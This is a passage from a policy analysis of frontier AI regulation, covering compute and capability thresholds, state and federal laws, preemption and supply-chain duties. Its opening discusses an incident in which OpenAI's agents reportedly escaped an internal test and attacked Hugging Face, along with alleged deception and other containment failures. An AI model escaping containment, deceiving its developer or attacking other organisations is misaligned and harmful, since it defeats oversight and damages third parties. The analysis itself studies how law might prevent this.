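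A near-miss rule like the one in New York's original RAISE Act would have done more. An escape followed by an attack on another company would probably have counted as evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it. But the 72 hours would have started only once OpenAI had good reason to suspect the attack, and Hugging Face found it first.

The EU's Code of Practice also calls for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, even when nobody is injured, but the European Commission could not yet enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models when the attack happened.

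### With the whole company covered

A law that applied to OpenAI because of its size or research spending would have avoided any argument about how much compute each model used. It would also have covered internal tests, unreleased models and several models working together. Under the regular disclosures that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, OpenAI might have had to tell the government about dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models. Those disclosures could have revealed the pattern behind the alleged 80 incidents, if enough of them happened before July.

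Changing only which companies the law covers would have made little difference. OpenAI is probably already a large frontier developer under SB 53, so the state already had authority over it. But the law did not clearly require OpenAI to contain the test or report the escape. A law that covered every large AI company but copied SB 53's definition of an incident would have left the same dispute about deception.

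The table shows how each rule would have applied to OpenAI. The entries for rules other than SB 53 are inferences, because those laws are hypothetical.

| Rule | Before the attack | After the attack | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted | Had to publish and follow a safety framework covering internal use | Report required only if the deception definition applied | Training compute; whether the deception showed catastrophic risk |
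| Capability trigger | Containment duties only if an earlier test had shown the ability | Duties likely, once the ability was clear | Where the threshold is; how many agents are tested together |
| Deployed-system duty, starting at release | None for the unreleased model or the internal test | None specific to the test | Whether Sol's release brings its internal version under the rule |
| System duty, starting at serious internal use | Isolation, monitoring and testing | Investigation and fresh tests | Whether an isolated evaluation counts as serious use |
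| Harm threshold alone | None | None | Very little, given the known damage |
| Near-miss reporting | Possibly a duty to watch for incidents | Report probably required | When OpenAI had grounds to believe it had happened |
| Whole-company coverage | Depends on the duties attached | Depends on the duties attached | Contents of the law |

### How much one case can settle

The attack shows that a developer can lose control of its models and harm another company before it releases them. A law that applies only from release or from the first injury can't deal with that. One example establishes this gap but doesn't show how often such events happen. KQED reported that, by late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. Their competitors may have disclosed none because their security is better, their detection is poorer or they are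 less candid.

The public also knows about this case partly because the victim, Hugging Face, is a technology company that could detect the intrusion and publish its findings. A hospital or a small supplier might not have been able to do either, and OpenAI might then have taken longer to find out what its agents had done.

The case also makes a law based on company size look good, because OpenAI is a very large company running its own models on its own computers. The same law might not have applied if a small firm had lost control of a specialised model, or if an integrator had given another company's model too many permissions. Rules on internal testing would not stop an attack by criminals using a downloaded model.

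## Can a company know in advance what the law requires of it?

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the developer commits most of that money before the model exists. The more the legislature leaves for a regulator, an auditor or a court to decide, the harder it is for the developer to know beforehand which legal duties will apply to the model.

### Rules and standards

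Legal theorists distinguish rules, which lawmakers spell out in advance, from standards, which get their exact content later, when someone judges a particular case. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner set out the economics of the choice in a 1974 article, *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*. A precise rule makes outcomes easier to predict, which deters violations and avoids lawsuits. But it is harder to write, covers some harmless conduct while missing some harmful conduct, and goes out of date sooner.

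Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ mainly in when someone decides what the law requires. A lawmaker writing a rule decides once, while under a standard each company has to predict the answer and each court has to work it out, so a precise rule is more worthwhile when the same problem comes up often. Suppose a regulator spends an extra $5 million on writing an exact method for counting compute, and the method saves $250,000 in legal and technical advice per model. The savings would cover the expense after 20 models, and Epoch AI's median projection was that about 30 models would exceed the American threshold by 2027. The same effort would be harder to justify for an emergency that happens once a decade.

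Kaplow also distinguished a rule's precision from its simplicity. A speed limit could vary with the weather and vehicle type and still be a rule. A compute threshold misses small dangerous models because it relies on one number. Lawmakers could add other numbers if they accepted a longer and more expensive rule.

Training compute comes closest to a pure rule. A harm threshold is also a number, but nobody can count the victims until after the disaster, so beforehand a developer has to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", which is a standard. A capability trigger can take either form. A law that named a test, a score and a token limit would be a rule, and it might go out of date as quickly as ExploitBench did. If the law instead covered any model that gives "expert-level" help with a weapon, it would last longer but leave room to argue about who counts as an expert. Laws on deployed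 systems combine rules and standards. A company can look up whether recruitment is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, but it has to judge whether a change to its product is "substantial".

A law can define precisely which models it covers and still leave the developer's duties vague. A developer can calculate whether California's SB 53 covers its model, but the act doesn't specify how much safety is enough. This vagueness sometimes helps the company. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI publish as much as its competitors do.

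### Which operations count

A compute threshold is less certain than it looks, because lawmakers have to decide which operations count toward the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several disputes, including one over failed runs. Training runs often crash, and the developer restarts from a saved checkpoint. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations and a fault forces it to repeat a tenth of the work. Its chips have performed 1.045 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold, but only 9.5 × 10^25 contributed to the finished model. It is also unclear whether to count operations spent on an experimental training technique that brings no improvement.

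Synthetic data, meaning training material written by another model, raises a similar problem. By a common approximation, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it processes. A model using 200 billion parameters would therefore need about 4 × 10^24 operations to write 10 trillion tokens, which is 4% of the American threshold and 40% of the European one. The EU counts these operations, but the definitions in the American state laws don't mention them.

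Post-training can also make a compute forecast wrong. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that post-training took 10% to 20% of a model's total compute, up from about 1% when legislators first proposed compute thresholds. If a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and post-training makes up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26, which would exceed a threshold of 10^26. The developer may not decide how much reinforcement learning to do until it has finished pre-training, the most expensive stage, and seen how the model performs.

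Larger disputes would arise if models kept learning after release. One option is to count every operation used to run such a model. If the 200-billion-parameter model processed a trillion tokens a day, it would use 4 × 10^23 operations daily and reach 10^26 in 250 days, however little training it had before release. The alternative is to count only operations that change the weights, but learning and answering may overlap too much to separate cleanly.

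The hardest case is a model designed by another model. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient architecture, then uses that architecture to train a second model that stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the second model should count as covered because of its origin, and whether the answer should change if human researchers also contributed. The second model might then design a third. If coverage passed to every descendant, a law could eventually cover almost every model, but if it never passed on, developers could avoid the law by using covered models to design new ones.

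Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could settle each of these disputes, but they worry that states will do so differently, even with similar wording, so that a model counts as a frontier model in one state but not in another. Companies would also have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit their training records. The practical effect is small for now, because restarts, synthetic data and post-training matter mostly for models already near the threshold. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 operations knows that it will be covered. Continual learning and AI-designed models are more serious problems because they could change the count by far more than 10% or 20%.

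### What vagueness costs

Replacing compute with a direct measure of risk would require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Levy and Perl found that the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention do not quantify acceptable risk. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) at least defines a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the size and probability of both.

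This definition is hard to apply in advance. Suppose a model should bring $20 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. Experts could easily disagree by that much. The result also depends on total benefits and expected losses instead of the value of each precaution. At the lower probability, the model would pass even if the developer left out a $1 million safeguard that would halve the risk and prevent $2.5 billion in expected losses.

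Under the bill, a federally licensed private assessor, called an independent verification organisation, would judge whether the largest developers meet this standard. A developer that gets a bad verdict must reply in writing within 14 days with its planned corrections. It can face penalties for withholding records or failing to reply, but the penalty provisions don't list inadequate precautions as a violation. Bullock made a similar complaint about the earlier Great American AI Act draft, under which a developer might not have to do "anything meaningful" about an auditor's recommendations. Without such a penalty, the vague standard is less of a problem for companies, but the law is also weaker.

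Another drawback of capability triggers is that test results come late, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that some abilities may remain indeterminate even after training. Suppose a company expects a new model to earn $100 million a month, with a 20% chance that a test result will delay its release by six months. On average, the company loses $120 million in sales. It can plan for that loss if it knows roughly how likely the result is and what will follow from it, but not if the legislature has also left the consequences open.

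States could also reach different findings about the same model. In the earlier 50-task example, measurement error gave a model just below the threshold a 28% chance of being covered. If three states each ran such a test independently, they would have a 60% chance of disagreeing about whether their laws covered the model. They would disagree more often if they chose different tasks or different limits on computation. States could avoid this by accepting one another's results or relying on a single federal test.

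### The federal actions of June 2026

In June 2026, the federal government restricted the release of frontier models because of their capabilities, though no statute set a capability threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the change to April, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe".

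The order that President Trump signed on 2 June created only a voluntary process. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that it instructs the national security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then ask whether the framework covers an unreleased model. According to Lawfare, participating companies would give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

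Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Bullock writes that the directive in practice required Anthropic to end public access to Fable entirely, presumably because the company couldn't check every user's nationality. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, by Lawfare's account. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

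Critics with different views on regulation concluded that the government now had a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had really set up involuntary preapproval, and cited the treatment of both companies as confirmation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only, and added that the administration had reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and raised the suspicion that the government was partly pursuing its long feud with Anthropic.

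The administration says that the review is voluntary and that AI needs little regulation. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and officials have since said they aim to balance innovation and safety. The order's text supports the claim that the review is voluntary. But after 12 June, a developer that declined had to consider that the government might force its model off the market after launch. Taking part offered no clear protection either. CSIS notes that Anthropic already had an agreement to let the government evaluate its models before release.

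Calling this a licensing system may make it sound more orderly than it was. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect a written decision and appeal a refusal. Bullock finds that Anthropic had no due process, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reports that interventions "without clear rules" created major uncertainty. On 11 June, Anthropic could not have learned from any public threshold that it would have to withdraw Fable the next day.

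There is a case for some discretion. The government could act within days on an ability that no legislature had anticipated, whereas none of the three state laws lets a regulator stop a release because the model is dangerous. Bullock says the decision may have been justified, depending on how serious the vulnerability was. Kaplow's theory also supports using standards for rare and unfamiliar events. But courts usually make a standard clearer over time by publishing their decisions, and companies can't learn from a classified test or an unpublished framework.

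### An emergency power with limits

The FRONTIER Act would replace this kind of improvisation with a written procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would have to state the facts, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, but it would lapse within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only after a new finding. The developer could request a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on this ground.

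These limits would have helped Anthropic less than they seem to. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The June restrictions lasted 19 days, so the government could have imposed and lifted the same restrictions under the bill without a court reviewing the facts. A hearing decision might not have come in time either, because the developer has 10 days to apply and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide.

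The word "imminent" also sets a weaker requirement than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now or soon, but the harm could be years away. A court might interpret the term more strictly. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring a substantial chance of the harm itself within a stated period, such as 90 days.

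The government might also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for its action. The bill's limits apply only to action taken in substantial part because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who restricted a model to keep its technology from a foreign competitor could argue that ordinary export-control law still applied. The bill would therefore make one kind of intervention more predictable, but officials would still have discretion to intervene in other ways.

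### Development, deployment and the states

The distinction between building a model and using it could also determine which government may regulate it. The draft Great American AI Act would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, a federal override known as preemption, Roll Call reported in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). States could still regulate use and deployment. Laws of general application and existing rights to sue would also survive, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

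Bullock quotes the draft's definition of development, which covers what a developer does with a model "prior to its deployment" and expressly includes training, fine-tuning, and evaluating whether the model meets safety or capability thresholds for release. A safety test before release therefore counts as development, even if its only purpose is to make deployment safer. The table applies the definition to several possible state duties. The results are inferences, since no court has interpreted the draft.

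| State duty | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Developer must publish a safety framework for training and release | Blocked |
| Developer must test a model for a dangerous ability before release | Blocked |
| Developer must isolate a model during internal hacking tests | Probably blocked, if the model is unreleased |
| Company using an agent must limit its permissions and log its actions | Allowed |
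| Chatbot operator must prevent certain answers, which requires retraining | Uncertain |
| Company must pay damages for harm caused by carelessness | Allowed |

A capability trigger would thus become mainly a federal matter, while states could attach duties to deployed systems. Internal use would not fit neatly into either category. A company may never deploy a model that it uses in-house, and until it does, a state rule on that use might count as regulating development. California could still bring a case like its suit over the Hugging Face attack, because that suit relies on general laws, but the state might not be able to require better containment of unreleased models before an attack happens.

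States might not be able to escape the ban by relabelling a development rule as a deployment rule. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a state rule on chatbots might fail if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock expects the draft to block parts of Texas and Colorado law as well as the three frontier acts. Other commentators think it would block only the frontier acts and similar laws. No earlier pre-emption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so companies might wait years for the courts to settle what it covers.

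The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. Its official summary names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. A duty to isolate dangerous tests doesn't clearly fall under transparency, audits or incident reporting, so states might still be able to impose one. However, the ban has no three-year limit, and whether "new" duties include those that states have already enacted could be disputed.

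The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would prevent a patchwork of state requirements, which would address Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern about conflicting counts. But pre-emption is itself uncertain while Congress is still debating it. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Even if the larger draft passed, a company planning a model for 2030 wouldn't know whether state laws would apply again by then. Bullock thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block state laws that may become necessary as AI improves.

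### Ways to make the law more predictable

A safe harbour is a precise way to be sure of complying with a vaguer law. For compute, it could remove most disputes over counting. The law might guarantee that a model is outside its scope if all operations, including those for failed runs and synthetic data, total less than 5 × 10^25. Only developers near the real threshold would then have to do the careful count. AI-designed models would still need a separate rule.

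A safe harbour for safety duties is riskier. It might protect a developer that followed an approved testing method and fixed the problems it found. The EU's Code of Practice offers less protection, because developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance but following it isn't conclusive proof. A full safe harbour would give more certainty, but companies might do only what it requires, even after new evidence shows that to be inadequate. The protection should therefore end after a set time and never cover a danger that the developer actually knew about. The FRONTIER Act makes licensed assessors immune from most lawsuits over models they have assessed, but it gives developers no equivalent protection for passing an assessment.

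Companies could also ask for an advance ruling. The US tax authority issues private letter rulings, in which it tells a taxpayer how the law applies to a planned transaction. An AI regulator could rule on a proposed compute count before training, or on whether adding a tool to an agent would require new tests. The review under the June order is similar, since a developer may ask whether its unreleased model qualifies. But to make planning easier, the regulator would have to answer by a deadline, give reasons and stand by its answer unless the facts changed. It could also publish a version of the ruling without trade secrets so that competitors could learn from it.

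A regulator can't rule on a model's capability until there is a model to test, but it could approve the test plan in advance, including the tasks, the token limit and the score at which duties begin. The developer would then know what the law would require at each possible score before it learned its model's score.

Technical standards could supply much of the missing detail. Despite the name, they often work as rules in Kaplow's sense, because they give exact methods. One standard might define how to count restarted runs, and another how much computation a hacking test must allow. Bullock points out that Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted" standards but gives no state agency explicit power to define that phrase. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements and approve each assessor's methods. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American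 Innovation, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into the statute, because the methods can change as AI does. Two licensed assessors might still judge the same developer differently, so the department would need to compare their results.

Any precise rule for AI will need frequent revision, and companies can plan for revisions if they know when to expect them. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and wouldn't apply to earlier obligations, which would give a developer time to adjust a training run. But the department could only raise the thresholds, even though officials would be supposed to consider efficiency gains when setting them. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would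 take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years.

A power only to raise the threshold protects small developers from a sudden expansion of the law, but it also lets more capable models fall outside it. Congress could keep most of that protection and still allow reductions by limiting how far the threshold could fall in a single review and applying each new figure only to training runs that start after it takes effect. A company would then know, before paying for a training run, which threshold would apply to its model.

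## Who would bear the duties, and at what cost?

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) gave lawyers a starting point for allocating duties by proposing that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For some AI risks, that is clearly the developer. Suppose a filter against requests for help with pathogens costs a developer $5 million. If 2,000 integrators each had to build their own for $50,000, they would spend $100 million, and an attacker would look for the weakest filter. But a developer can't cheaply prevent a hospital's booking agent from making mistakes, because it may not know the hospital exists.

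### What each company knows and controls

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), Chris Reed of Queen Mary University of London and five student researchers find that knowledge about AI risks is divided among the companies in a supply chain. Developers know their models' limitations but not how others will use the models. Integrators adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs, but are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Deployers understand their own use best but may never hear of flaws that a developer has already found. Companies that rent out computing power know who their customers are and how many chips they use, and can cut them off, but usually cannot judge whether a model's advice is good.

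A firm with 20 employees might sell a hospital an agent that handles referral letters. A small model, which the firm downloaded free from Company A, extracts the medical details from each letter. A larger model, which Company B runs on rented cloud servers, ranks patients by urgency and books their appointments. If A's model omits an important detail from 2% of the hospital's 1,000 weekly letters, and B's model then ranks half of those patients too low, ten patients a week will wait too long. Each model may still have done well in its own developer's tests.

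| Company | What it could test | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | How often its model omits details from typical letters | What B's model does with an incomplete record |
| Developer B | How its model ranks complete and incomplete records; dangerous abilities with safeguards off | How often A's model omits something |
| Integrator | Both models together, with the permissions they will have | How B's model behaves without safeguards; how busy hospital staff use the rankings |
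| Hospital | Results for its own patients; whether staff catch mistakes | Which model caused a mistake, and why |
| Cloud company | Whether the service stays online and keeps customers' data separate | Whether a ranking is medically sound |

The integrator is best placed to prevent this error. It might spend $50,000 on software that compares the extracted details with the original letter. If it had 100 hospital customers and each instead paid someone $5,000 a year to recheck a sample of letters, the total would be $500,000 a year. But the hospital may be the only one to notice that a local clinic uses an abbreviation neither model understands, so it needs a duty to monitor results and report problems. Assigning every duty to the party with the lowest costs would leave out precautions that only the others can take.

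The American frontier laws would impose no duties on the integrator or the hospital here. Company B would have duties if its model exceeded the compute threshold, but they would concern catastrophic risk, not delayed appointments.

### Getting information to the company that needs it

Reed and colleagues cite the view that it is fair to hold a company accountable for a risk only if the company knows about the risk and can control it. In the hospital example, no single company both knows about and can control every risk. The law can move the duty to the company that knows about the risk, or require that company to share what it knows.

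The EU relies heavily on companies sharing information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model's developer must give integrators documents covering the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. But developers of free, open-source models may be exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, so Company A might not have to give the firm any documents. Company B's documents would describe its model in general, but wouldn't show how that model responds to A's omissions.

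An EU amendment published in July 2026 deals with customers who put a system to a new use. A hospital that used a general office agent for a high-risk medical task, for example, would take on the legal duties of the system's supplier. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the original supplier would have to cooperate. Gardhouse and colleagues add that this includes disclosing the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and giving the hospital technical access for testing. But a supplier owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt its system for high-risk use, so a cautious supplier might include that statement in every contract.

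These rules also don't cover everyone whose product affects the agent. The company that makes the hospital's booking software is neither a model developer nor the agent's supplier, even if a confusing response from that software leads the agent to cancel an appointment. Gardhouse and colleagues think it is unclear whether contracts with such toolmakers will produce enough information.

The wider difficulty has been called a "many-hands problem", because knowledge, control and responsibility are divided among so many parties that nobody has a complete view of the risk. The EU AI Act assigns duties to several companies, but it assumes that those further down the chain can manage risks using the information their suppliers give them. An integrator may also need technical means to monitor or override the agent, which documents can't provide.

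### Being regulated for someone else's AI

Reed and colleagues examined British rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services, as well as the EU AI Act. Most of these rules fall on the organisation using the AI, which the researchers conclude can be liable for risks it can neither understand nor control. They propose keeping that organisation primarily responsible but bringing its suppliers into the regulatory system. Microsoft funded the research. The funding doesn't suggest an obvious bias, because Microsoft supplies AI to regulated businesses and the proposal could add to its duties.

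Deployers always control whether to use the AI at all, which is a good reply to their complaint. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because choosing to rely on a system brings responsibility for the results. The same reasoning would make a hospital responsible for stopping an agent once the hospital had evidence of harm, even if it couldn't explain the cause. It would be harder to justify penalising the hospital for a hidden flaw that only Company B could have found.

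Liability based on what a deployer knew can discourage monitoring, much as a capability trigger can discourage testing. Reed and colleagues note that careful records may prove that a company knew about a problem, while a company that keeps few records can plausibly claim ignorance. As with testing, the remedy is to require the records in any case.

British financial regulation shows how a duty on one company can change the behaviour of its suppliers. A bank that outsources important computing work must ensure that the supplier cooperates with the regulator, discloses developments that could affect the service and allows access to data and premises. Cloud companies responded by offering special contracts for financial firms. But a large bank has more bargaining power than a 20-person company buying access to a frontier model.

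Some suppliers are too important to be governed by contracts alone. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves and undergo a review every year, and must test how they would handle disruptions. Similar duties would suit a cloud company better than a duty to check medical advice, because one outage could stop the whole service if both models in the hospital's agent ran on that company's servers.

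Developers can also pass duties on to their customers, so start-ups may object even to a rule that covers only large developers. Company B might meet its own safety duties by requiring customers to verify users' identities, accept audits or let it retain prompts, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5 in GitHub's Copilot. A hospital might be unable to let Company B retain prompts that contain patient records, and the integrator would then have to find another model or lose the sale.

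Under EU guidelines, a model developer's duties can pass to a company that builds the model into its own system (European Commission, 2025). If the developer clearly bars customers from distributing or using its model in the EU, but an integrator sells a system containing the model there anyway, the integrator should count as the model's supplier. A small firm could then have to provide technical documentation for a model it had no part in training.

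### The warning from Texas HB 1709

Texas HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025, shows how quickly duties on use can spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to each produce risk management plans and "algorithmic impact assessments" for systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or opportunities such as banking, education or jobs. Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed the same basic framework.

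The word "decision" caused the difficulty because it covered minor choices on the way to a final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the business might need an impact assessment just for posting it, and another for using a language model to draft the job description. Some of the required answers concern technical details that even AI researchers would struggle to provide.

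Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the employer in this example as a small business, but they also report that the bill exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small, so the example better fits a medium-sized or large employer. Still, many more companies hire staff than train frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of companies training such models in the United States at five to ten.

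They worry more that the paperwork would slow the spread of useful AI. A branch manager who could otherwise try a new tool might have to ask head office, which would have to weigh the legal risk. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding's argument that the economic gains from a general-purpose technology come mostly from many people finding uses for it rather than from the original invention. They don't estimate how much HB 1709 would have cost or how many companies would have given up on AI.

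HB 1709 also targeted discrimination, which required a far wider scope than a law against catastrophic risk would need. A system-level safety law could leave out job advertisements and apply only to agents with dangerous permissions. The bill is good evidence that a loose definition can turn ordinary customers into regulated companies, but it doesn't show that every duty on a deployed system would do so.

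### When a modifier becomes a developer

An integrator often trains a model further on examples from its own field. At some point, it has changed the model enough that it should take on a developer's duties. In the EU, it reaches that point when the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". As a guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

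Almost all fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. Suppose A's model has 8 billion parameters and took 10^24 operations to train, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^23. The integrator trains it three times on 10,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, or 30 million tokens in all. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning takes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, less than 1/200,000 of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

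The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same additional training data requires more computation on a larger model. A fixed number would therefore treat equal changes to large and small models differently. The Commission also reasons that the original developer can't foresee what such an extensive modification will do, so the modifier should assess the new risks.

Many developers keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines set a substitute threshold for firms that modify a model without knowing the original figure or being able to estimate it. The substitute is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a firm that knew this could use up to 10^26 before crossing its threshold. A firm that didn't know would reach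 the substitute threshold with a thirtieth of that. A developer's secrecy could therefore lead to extra legal duties for its customer.

A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission also expects the modifier to assess and reduce the new model's systemic risks. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear which of them made the modification. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor, which would often favor treating the developer as the modifier.

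The compute test works poorly for dangerous changes that need little training. Someone could remove a model's refusals, or train it on a small set of unpublished biological data, with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that the change in risk was significant, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice might interpret the Act differently.

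The American state laws have no equivalent test. They count later fine-tuning towards a model's compute total, but the Illinois General Assembly's text defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Read most naturally, this means that a company that adds a little training to another firm's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer, even if it removes the safeguards. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a threshold of $10 million spent on modifying a model. A fixed sum is easier to check than a fraction of an undisclosed figure, but it becomes less meaningful as training gets cheaper.

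### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Advocates had wanted audits in the earlier state laws, and the delay gives the industry about a year and a half to build auditing expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

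The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which covers the company's safety framework, transparency reports and statements about risk. The auditor must describe any material departures, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. The audit wouldn't cover the hospital agent.

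The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. It may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive files at its offices. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

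The developer pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove that incentive by choosing the auditor and sending the developer the bill.

The maximum penalty for failing to have an audit is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. The act doesn't estimate what an audit will cost. If it cost $2 million, skipping it once could be cheaper for that company than complying, though the company would also risk its reputation and a larger penalty the next year. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, both the penalty and the audit fee would be negligible.

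From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and pay a "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the act. If that cost were $2 million and five companies qualified, equal shares would be $400,000 each, but the act doesn't specify whether shares should be equal or depend on revenue. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day in addition to any unpaid fee.

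A company that already follows the California and New York laws will have done some of the work needed to comply with Illinois's. Levi and colleagues suggest using the time before 2028 to work out how to combine the three compliance programmes. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law if that law requires equivalent incident reports and audits.

### What estimates of compliance costs can show

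The best-known estimates come from the European Commission's impact assessment for its 2021 proposal of the AI Act. It estimated that meeting the requirements for high-risk systems would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to about 5% to 9% of the system's value. Deployers might spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

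A supporting study, led by researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated the cost of the quality management system that a supplier would need. A company starting without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it, for a five-year total of €550,000 to €687,000. A supplier with 1,000 hospital customers could recover this by charging each one less than €700, while a start-up with ten customers would have to charge each one €55,000 or more.

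These estimates are official, but the Commission was also promoting its own bill. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, predicted in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small company deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The Commission's study team objected that the €31 billion figure applied the costs of high-risk systems to AI spending in general. The €400,000 figure is more defensible because it is close to the study's highest set-up cost plus one year of maintenance.

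These figures are a poor guide to the cost of frontier safety duties because they predate today's agents and mostly cover documentation, human oversight and quality control, rather than tests of whether an agent can break into a hardened network. They do show that fixed costs matter more to a small integrator than the cost of checking one more system. David Sacks objects to a low compute threshold on the same grounds, but the objection is stronger for system-level duties because far more small companies build agents than train large models.

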